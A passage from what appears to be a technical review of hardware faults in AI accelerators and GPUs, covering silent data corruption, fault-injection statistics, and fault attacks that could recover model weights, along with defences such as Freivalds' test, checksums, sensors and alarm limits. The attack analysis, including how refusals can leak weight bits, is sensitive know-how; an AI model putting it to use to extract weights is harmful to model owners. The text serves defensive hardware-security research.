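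They recommend that simulations stop treating each wrong value as an independent one-bit error. A simulation should first choose the defective part and the operation, then sample the type of error according to how often each type was measured. If the error is a bit change, the simulation should also sample the number and position of the changed bits from measurements, and repeat the errors at the observed intervals.

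This is good evidence against the one-bit assumption for permanent defects, but the exact percentages may not apply to other chips. The model had only two processing blocks, and the test programs were not neural networks. Tung and colleagues argue that other local defects would spread along the same paths as the ones they simulated, but they did not test this.

### How the place of a fault decides the damage

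In a systolic array, a single flipped bit can spoil one output or a whole column of them. *ENFOR-SA* simulates an array of 8 × 8 units in which each unit adds up one output value while the weights move from left to right:

| Where one bit flips | Outputs that can be wrong |
|---|---|
| Weight register in the first column | Up to eight, because the units to the right reuse the weight |
| Weight register in the last column | One |
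| Running total | One |
| Signal that marks an input as valid | One, because the unit skips a multiplication |
| Signal that passes totals down the column | The unit's own output and all those below it |

In ResNet-50, a flip in a weight register corrupted the layer's output about 70% of the time in the first column and 37% to 49% of the time in the last. Flips in the control signals changed the predicted class about 1% of the time in the top row and about 0.4% in the bottom row.

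Jonckers and colleagues left out control signals and did not count wrong outputs per fault, but they showed that a register's vulnerability depends on how long it holds a value as well as on its position. The accumulator is vulnerable partly because it holds a total over many clock cycles, which gives a fault more chances to hit it. The same is true of the registers used for max pooling. In the smallest array they tested, almost 18% of bit flips in these registers changed the final scores of a small digit-recognition network without changing the predicted class.

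### Chips in particle beams

Cosmic radiation causes transient faults, which researchers can produce faster by placing a chip in a particle beam. Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, with a dose equal to 104 million years of natural exposure on Earth. The faults corrupted rectangular regions of a layer's output instead of single bits. The team then simulated these rectangular faults in software, and the predicted failure rates were on average within a factor of 1.7 of those measured in the beam. Radiation faults on TPUs therefore do not support the one-bit model, and neither do permanent defects on GPUs.

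Faults in protected memory are easier to notice. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports that in Google's proton tests of a newer TPU, HBM errors appeared as uncorrectable ECC errors and stopped the test.

A transient strike can also have a lasting effect if it changes something the chip stores. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reports a test of an FPGA accelerator in which a corrupted state persisted through a whole block of inputs. In one sequence, the device kept returning the same class until the researchers reloaded the circuit as scheduled. The program continued running during the sequence, and the system log and power readings showed nothing unusual.

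### Defects that come and go

A permanent defect may cause errors only for certain inputs, or only at certain temperatures, voltages or clock speeds. Engineers call such a defect intermittent. Wear and manufacturing flaws missed in testing can both cause intermittent defects.

ByteDance has published two studies of GPUs in its own clusters that silently compute wrong results. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs. Tests before deployment had found only a quarter of the defects, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. When the researchers repeated the computation that had first exposed each GPU's defect, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. One GPU made errors only when the inputs lay in certain ranges. The defective GPUs' ECC counters, status registers, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same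 as those of healthy GPUs.

The other study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that checks computations during training. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one in about 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would have an incident about every 220 years, and a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every eight days. The true rate is probably higher because the system checked only some of the computations. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

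The same defect can also produce different errors. Lei and colleagues repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times and saw three wrong results: a number near 0, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. On another GPU, the errors appeared at regular intervals, mostly in groups of four neighbouring values. They traced these errors to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit, whose other circuits calculated correctly. This pattern resembles those that Tung and colleagues found in simulation.

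One-bit errors do occur. Lei and colleagues found a stored 32-bit number in which one bit had changed, and the memory's ECC had not reported it. All the incidents they detected came from lasting defects, but a system that confirms errors by reproducing them may be less likely to catch a one-time particle strike.

### What defects do to language models

Most language models survive a defective GPU during training, but some suffer damage that nobody notices. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in NVIDIA's H100 GPU and collected over 6,000 error patterns. A defect in a matrix unit produced small patches of wrong values, one in an arithmetic unit scattered outliers, and one in the cache corrupted a whole row of a matrix. They replayed such patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of the small language models GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. Their simulation gave one-bit changes more weight than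 larger ones, which fits poorly with Tung and colleagues' findings, although several people worked on both studies.

Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, within 1% of normal. Defects that caused errors in at most 1% of training steps made no measurable difference. Of the other runs, some crashed, some got steadily worse, and some finished with a worse model and no warning. In a fourth group, the training curve looked normal but the weights drifted away from those of a healthy run, and the resulting models did worse on two language tests.

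Number formats with fewer bits gave fewer bad models but more crashes. In GPT-2 Small, 41.9% of runs crashed with an 8-bit floating-point format and 16.7% with FP16. Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format as most resilient because its results varied least, but their ranking gives little weight to crashes.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied transient errors instead. At 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values on one GPU. Lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each word influences another in a transformer. These errors changed the training error only slightly at first, because a softmax and later additions hid them, but the model kept learning from the distorted influences. Errors in most other places caused larger disturbances that faded.

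Inference doesn't change the weights, so a wrong activation affects only the answer in progress. But damage done during training stays in the weights, so every healthy device that runs the model gives the same slightly worse answers, and there are no differing outputs to compare.

### What a simulation can estimate

Testing every possible fault takes too long. According to *ENFOR-SA*, covering one small image network, ResNet-20, would take 17 million simulations and months of computing. Researchers therefore use statistical fault injection: they simulate a random sample of faults and estimate the share that changes the prediction. If n random faults change it with frequency p, the usual 95% margin of error is

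1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 10 of 1,000 faults change the prediction, the estimated rate is 1%, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. With 100,000 faults and the same rate, the margin shrinks to 0.06 points.

The formula covers only sampling error, so a larger sample won't correct the estimate if real faults differ from the simulated ones. *ENFOR-SA* compared flips in the software's values with flips in the simulated hardware, using nearly 42 million faults. On average across ten networks, 2.98% of the software faults changed the predicted class, but only 0.55% of the hardware faults did. For one small vision transformer, the rates were 9.95% and 0.91%. The software method starts with a value that is already wrong, while many flips in hardware registers never reach a result.

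Simulations also often leave out faults that are awkward to model. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) ignores cases in which one particle flips several bits, and assumes that the hardware protects the control logic. These choices simplify the simulation but exclude the rectangular error patterns seen in the beam tests and the control faults that did the most damage in the GPU study. Sadati Seyedmahaleh's thesis, *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection* (2025), proposes, as a compromise, measuring the error patterns in a small number of hardware experiments and reproducing them in fast software.

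Accidents and attacks need different fault models. The average effect of a random fault predicts how often a device will fail by accident. An attacker looks for the worst fault, as in the Bit-Flip Attack, and a random sample will probably miss it. A single flipped bit also describes rowhammer or a precise laser better than it describes a worn-out GPU, while an electromagnetic pulse can change millions of bits.

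### Could an accident leak the weights?

An accidental error could at best reveal a few numbers in the last layer of a network, and even that would take unusual luck. By contrast, Sullivan and colleagues recovered RSA private keys from accidental errors. Someone observing a neural network has no public key for detecting a wrong result and no signed message to use in place of the correct one, and they would learn nothing about a weight from most errors.

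Attackers first have to notice the error. A wrong prediction doesn't by itself reveal a fault, because networks also make mistakes on working hardware. ByteDance finds its silent errors by repeating computations, which requires the weights. An outsider can send the same input several times and check whether the output changes. This works only if the service normally gives identical answers, which many GPU services do not. Zheng and colleagues found that making training exactly repeatable changed its speed by less than 0.01%, so operators may increasingly do so for their own checks. Repeatable inference would also make accidental errors easier for customers to spot.

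Repeating the input can also give the correct output if the error was transient or the second request goes to a healthy GPU. If the only device has a permanent defect, every run may contain the same error, and the observer would need a second device running the same model.

The fault's location is the hardest part. ResNet-50 performs about 4 billion multiplications per image, and a last layer with ten classes accounts for 20,480 of them, so a random wrong multiplication would fall in the last layer about once in 200,000 errors. Even there, the *SNIFF* formula works only if the fault reverses a sign or removes a product. Real errors often cover a block of values, and their effects on the scores add up. Adding measuring code to locate the fault can even disturb it. When Zheng and colleagues did this, the error rates of two defective GPUs fell.

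The commonest error in the GPU study, a result of 0, would be useful if it hit exactly one logit. Suppose a defect always sets the logit y of one class to 0, and z and z' are the correct and faulty probabilities of that class. The other logits are unchanged, so

(1/z' − 1) / (1/z − 1) = exp(y)

The neuron in the first section had a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.58. If the defect set the logit to 0, the probability would fall to 0.33, and the odds against the class would rise by a factor of 2.72. The natural logarithm of that factor is 1, the true logit. An observer who knows the features could repeat this with 2,049 suitable images for ResNet-50 and solve for all the weights of the class, including the common offset that ordinary queries cannot reveal. If the defect set the logit to some other fixed number, only the calculated bias would be wrong.

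No one appears to have reported such a defect in a deployed model, and the control faults that produce zeros usually affect many values, not just one. The observer would also gain little from the defect, because ordinary queries are already enough to make a working copy of a last layer whose features are known.

A single accidental fault cannot reveal a whole network, because ten probabilities contain far too little information to determine the more than 11 million weights of ResNet-18. The owner of a device with a permanent defect could run any number of images through it, much like an attacker with a laser, but could not choose where the fault occurs. All of the observations would concern the same broken part of the chip.

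## What protects inference against fault analysis?

The simplest protection, which Boneh and colleagues recommended against their own attacks, is for the device to check every result before releasing it. A similar check exists for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in inference. It catches many wrong outputs, but it doesn't always keep the weights secret, because an attacker can learn something when the device refuses to release a result.

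For RSA, the check takes little computation if the public exponent is small. With an exponent of 3, the device cubes the signature, which takes two multiplications, and compares the result with the message. Computing the signature with a 1,024-bit modulus takes the equivalent of almost 400 such multiplications, even with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For larger exponents, Boneh and colleagues recommend a method by Adi Shamir. The device picks a small random number r and computes the two halves modulo p × r and q × r instead of p and q. Without a fault, both halves leave the same remainder when divided by r.

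With the toy key from earlier, the message 2 and r = 5, the halves are 2^43 mod 35 = 23 and 2^43 mod 55 = 8. Both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. If a fault turns 23 into 26, its remainder becomes 1, and the device withholds the signature. A random error goes undetected with probability about 1/r, or one in four billion for a 32-bit r. The trick doesn't cover errors in the final step, which combines the two halves.

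### A cheap check for a matrix product

A layer that processes many inputs at once multiplies a matrix of inputs, A, by a matrix of weights, B, to get C = AB. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check C without repeating the multiplication. The device picks a random vector r and compares Cr with A(Br). Computing Br first means that A(Br) takes only two products of a matrix and a vector.

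Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), Br is (17, 23) and A(Br) is (63, 143), which equals Cr. If a fault flips one bit of the 50, changing it to 34, the second entry of Cr becomes 43 + 2 × 34 = 111 instead of 143, and the test detects the fault.

To see how often an error can escape, let E be the difference between C and the true product. Then

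Cr − A(Br) = Er

If E is 0, the test always passes. If a row of E contains an error eⱼ, that row of Er is e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … + eₙrₙ. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of rⱼ makes this sum 0. If the device draws each entry from s equally likely values, it therefore misses an error with a probability of at most 1/s. With entries of 0 or 1, this bound is one half, and 20 repetitions reduce it to about one in a million. If s is large enough, a single test is enough.

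For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the test takes 3 × 4,096², or about 5.0 × 10⁷, multiplications. Computing the product itself takes 4,096³, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, which is about 1,365 times as many.

*Maverick* (2026) points out that the saving disappears when a layer processes only one input, because the layer itself then calculates only one matrix-vector product. But the weights stay the same between runs, so the device can calculate Br once and store it. For one input to a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the test then takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the layer.

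A stored r must remain secret. An attacker who knew that r was (1, 2) could cause errors of 2 and −1 in the same row, which cancel because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. To check a GPU that may be dishonest, *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) draws the secret vector only after fixing the result. Few physical attackers could control two errors precisely enough to make them cancel, so a secret stored vector probably suffices against faults.

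### What the test costs on a GPU

The test has much more overhead in practice than the number of multiplications suggests. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) applied it to products of 8-bit matrices on an NVIDIA H100. The paper used three random vectors and arithmetic modulo a 61-bit prime, which limits the chance of missing an error to 2⁻¹⁴¹ for 16,384 × 16,384 matrices.

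| Matrix size | Multiplication | Test | Test as a share of the multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.17 ms | 0.31 ms | 180% |
| 8,192 | 1.15 ms | 1.07 ms | 93% |
| 16,384 | 8.93 ms | 4.39 ms | 49% |
| 65,536 | 612.69 ms | 68.69 ms | 11% |

The H100 has special circuits for multiplying large matrices fast, but the test gains little from them because it spends most of its time rereading the three matrices from memory. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 32-bit floating-point numbers and ten random vectors. A simple version of the test added 200% to 2,900% overhead at small sizes and 3% to 12% at sizes of 16,384 and above.

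The test caught all 560 error patterns that Napolean and colleagues injected. They also built it into an 8-bit medical language model. Without protection, 20 of 27 injected faults silently changed the model's output. With protection, the system repaired all 30 faults and produced the correct text, but its speed fell from 11.4 to 7.9 tokens per second. This experiment used a single prompt. Most of the slowdown came from the prototype waiting for the main processor after every layer, so a better implementation might slow the model less.

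### Checksums

The checksum method, which Huang and Abraham introduced in 1984 as algorithm-based fault tolerance, uses a vector of ones instead of the random vector. In the example above, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by (11, 15) gives 41 and 93, which are also the sums of the rows of C. If a fault changes the 50 to 34, the second row adds up to 77 instead of 93, so the check detects the fault.

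Checksums add less overhead than the random test because a program can calculate them during the multiplication, when it is already using the numbers. Napolean and colleagues found no measurable overhead when they did this. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) measured an overhead of 6% to 13% for language models on NVIDIA L40S GPUs in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*.

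Checksums can miss errors that cancel out. If a fault changes the second row of C from (43, 50) to (59, 34), the row still adds up to 93. The random vector (1, 2) catches this, since 59 + 2 × 34 is 127 instead of 143. Adding up the columns as well helps, but four errors of equal size at the corners of a rectangle, with alternating signs, cancel in both directions. Napolean and colleagues tried this pattern 80 times on a published checksum scheme for 8-bit networks, and the scheme missed it every time. Such patterns are unlikely to arise by accident, but an attacker could aim for them.

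Some recent designs deliberately ignore some errors. *ReaLM* (2025) repeats a calculation only when the errors are large or frequent enough to harm a language model's answers, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) protects only selected layers. This makes sense for reliability, because networks tolerate many errors, but it is poorly suited to stopping fault analysis, where the attacker wants a modest error that leaves the rest of the calculation intact.

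### Small errors in floating point

With integers, the two sides of a check are equal unless an error has occurred. Floating-point rounding makes them differ slightly even on fault-free hardware, so the device must accept small differences. The classical formula for this tolerance multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the relative rounding error, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the result is about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format but about 32 in bfloat16, so the formula cannot be used there.

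Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, therefore measured the rounding differences in about 80 million rows of correct bfloat16 results. He set the tolerance so that a healthy GPU would raise a false alarm about once in a million multiplications. He then flipped single bits in the results of 4,096 by 4,096 multiplications:

| Flipped bit | Caught |
|---|---|
| Sign | 78% |
| Upper half of the exponent | 83% |
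| Lower half of the exponent | 69% |
| Upper four bits of the mantissa | 5% |
| Lower three bits of the mantissa | 0% |

Lowering the tolerance would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms. Real defects can be even harder to catch. In tests Khosla cites from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a checksum missed the errors on 14 of 15 faulty production machines, even in the 32-bit format.

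The checksum rarely caught flips in the upper mantissa bits, which changed results by 3% to 49%. The sign reversal in *SNIFF* would be near the low end of that range. In a sum of 2,048 products with random signs, one product is typically about 1/45 of the total, so reversing its sign changes the result by twice that, or around 4%. The checksum would probably be more sensitive on a last layer with ten classes, because it adds up far fewer outputs there and so has less rounding noise.

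Altenbernd and colleagues also tested a faster check, which adds less than 5% to the running time. It flags any output larger than the length of the input vector times the length of the weight vector, because a sum of products can never exceed this limit (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In ordinary layers of language models, this check caught 99% as many faults as the checksum.

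It cannot catch the *SNIFF* fault, because reversing the sign of a weight doesn't change the length of the weight vector. In the neuron from the first section, the inputs 2 and 1 and the weights 0.5 and −0.25 give a limit of 1.25. The correct sum without the bias is 0.75. Reversing the sign of the first product changes the sum to −1.25, which is just within the limit.

Eight-bit chips avoid the tolerance problem because their sums are exact. But none of these checks cover the steps outside the matrix products, such as the activation function, the softmax and the choice of the winning class. They would not detect the clock glitch that Malik and colleagues aimed at that last step.

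### Weights that are already wrong

A check also passes if it uses the same wrong weights as the calculation. If a memory fault turns the weight 5 into −123 before the multiplication starts, the chip multiplies correctly with −123 and the test calculates Br with −123 too, so both sides agree. Boneh and colleagues described the same problem for identification schemes, in which the fault hits a stored random number. Checking the calculation doesn't reveal the fault because the device calculates correctly from the wrong number, so they recommended protecting the stored values with error-detecting bits.

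A network's owner can use ECC, or store Br while the weights are intact so that a later change to the weights makes Cr differ from A(Br). Language models need further protection because they store intermediate values from earlier words and reuse them for each new word. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that their checks don't detect a wrong value once it is in this store.

Verifying the model when the device loads it isn't enough, since Kučerák and colleagues were able to corrupt it afterwards, while the Intel stick was idle. The stick's software can't read the weights back, so they suggest regularly running a few reference images and comparing the scores with stored ones. This would catch many lasting faults after some delay, but not a transient fault in a single run, which most of the attacks on weights use.

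### When the refusal is the signal

If a device checks every layer exactly and returns an error message whenever a check fails, it never releases the faulty probability, so an attacker cannot use the *SNIFF* formula. The safe-error attack still works because the error message reveals the bit, as Yen and Joye pointed out for cryptography.

The check could make this attack much easier. If it runs right after the multiplication and uses a Br stored earlier, it catches the error before a ReLU or rounding can hide it. One input would then be enough to test every bit of any weight that is multiplied by a nonzero value. Testing all eight bits of the 89,440 weights in the convolutional network of Hector and colleagues once would take about 715,000 faults, or 30 hours instead of the 5.1 years calculated earlier for 1,500 inputs. No one appears to have tried this on a network, but Yen and colleagues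 found a comparable side effect in RSA, where a protection against power analysis made a safe-error attack possible.

The device can instead correct the error and return the right answer, so the output reveals nothing about the fault. Napolean and colleagues found that repeating the multiplication was always faster than repairing individual numbers. Repeating it still takes extra time, which an attacker may be able to measure. Always running three copies and taking the majority result avoids this delay but triples the work, and each copy needs its own stored weights.

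Cipher designers have also tried protections that work without checking for faults. Those that Gierlichs, Schmidt and Tunstall describe in *Infective Computation and Dummy Rounds* let an error spread until the output is useless for calculating the key. A network that similarly scrambled its scores after a fault would defeat the *SNIFF* formula, but it would not stop a safe-error attacker, who needs to know only whether the scores changed.

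### Sensors and repeated runs

A sensor that detects the pulse or glitch itself raises an alarm whether the bit was 0 or 1, so the alarm, unlike a refusal, reveals nothing about the weight. Breier and colleagues cite a sensor that takes up 1.1% of the chip's area and detected 97% of laser injections and all electromagnetic ones.

The sensor must also detect a fault before the device releases its output. *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) summarises work in which voltage sensors on an FPGA detected memory faults and stuck-at faults in less than a second with almost no extra hardware. That is fast enough to warn an operator of a defect, but the accelerator in *Derailed* finished an image in 8.5 milliseconds, so an attacker could have the faulty output before the sensor detects the fault.

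*An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an MIT accelerator chip with built-in fault detection. Memory outside the chip holds the encrypted weights. The lowest bit of each 8-bit weight is a parity bit, set so that the weight has an even number of ones. The chip decrypts 64 weights at a time and checks their parity. Changing even one encrypted bit scrambles many weights in the block. If it scrambles all 64, each has a one-half chance of passing, so the whole block passes with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴. The encryption should also protect against safe-error attacks on the off-chip memory, because the attacker would learn only encrypted bits.

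To detect faults during computation, the chip runs the cipher alongside the network and uses it as a sensor. A pulse strong enough to disturb the network will probably also disturb the cipher, which has its own parity check. Maji and colleagues made 100,000 attempts each against the weights, the inputs and the computation, and the chip detected every one. They used only electromagnetic pulses from a probe 4 millimetres wide. A laser aimed at a single arithmetic unit might not affect the cipher.

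Running the whole calculation twice and comparing the results is the most general check, but it doubles the work. Breier and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat it by causing the same fault in both runs, which is harder if the device randomly varies the timing. The comparison also misses a lasting fault if both runs read the same wrong weight. Encoding the numbers with special codes takes about 75% more time, but it works only with fixed-point arithmetic and needs a 65-kilobyte table for each type of operation.

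### Limiting or blurring the output

Returning only the winning class defeats the *SNIFF* formula, and rounding the probabilities weakens it. Neither fully stops a safe-error attack, because an attacker can look for an input on which two classes are nearly tied, where even a small error changes the winner. Users also lose information about how certain the prediction is.

Hector and colleagues instead suggest multiplying groups of activations in the network's last convolutional layer by random factors between 0.9 and 1 at each run. This made the scores vary from run to run, so a changed score no longer revealed a fault. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 79.3%.

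An attacker can average the scores over many runs. Hector and colleagues compared two such averages for the same inputs, on the device's scale of 0 to 127. The typical difference was 7.7 for averages of two runs, 0.8 for 100 runs and 0.3 for 1,000, which is less than the smallest change the device can report. Averaging about 1,000 runs therefore largely undoes the protection, but the attacker has to repeat the fault in each run. For the 134 million faults that recovered 90% of the top bits, this would increase the time from 233 days to about 640 years. The protection would be much weaker against a fault that lasts for many runs, because the attacker would need to cause it only once.

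The defences differ in whether they prevent wrong answers, keep the weights secret, or do both:

| Defence | Cost | Wrong outputs | Learning weights from faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test on integers | 11% to 180% of the multiplication time on an H100 | Catches almost every error in a matrix product | Stops attacks that calculate with faulty outputs; refusals can help the safe-error attack |
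| Floating-point checksum | 6% to 13% more time | Catches most large errors | Can miss the small errors that an attacker wants |
| Cauchy–Schwarz limit | Under 5% more time | Catches most large errors | Does not stop *SNIFF* |
| Second run | 100% more time | Catches faults that differ between runs | Refusals can help the safe-error attack |
| Sensor | 1.1% more chip area | Stops faults it detects in time | Stops both kinds of attack if it detects the pulse |
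| MIT accelerator | 5.9% more area, 37% more energy | Caught all electromagnetic faults in tests | Should stop electromagnetic attacks; no laser test |
| Only the winning class | No scores for users | No effect | Stops the *SNIFF* formula, slows the safe-error attack |
| Random scaling | 0.1 percentage points of accuracy | No effect | Slows the safe-error attack, up to about 1,000 times |

### Stopping after a few alarms

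Even an imperfect detector can protect a network's weights if the device stops working after several alarms, because extracting them takes many faults. Suppose a sensor misses 3% of laser pulses and the device erases its secrets after ten alarms. An RSA attacker needs only one faulty signature and has about a 26% chance of getting a pulse past the sensor before the device erases the key. The *SNIFF* attack on the last layer of ResNet-50 needs 20,490 successful faults, but the attacker would get an average of only 0.3 pulses past the sensor before the device erases the weights.

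The limit on alarms also works when refusals leak information. If half the weight bits are 0, a safe-error attacker would learn about 20 of the convolutional network's roughly 715,000 bits before the tenth alarm. The device has to keep its alarm count when the power is off, or the attacker could reset the count by restarting the device.

However, a harmless disturbance or a failing chip could also trigger the alarms, and a vandal could destroy the model with a few pulses. The MIT accelerator responds more mildly. It can repeat the faulty step and warns the user if the errors continue.
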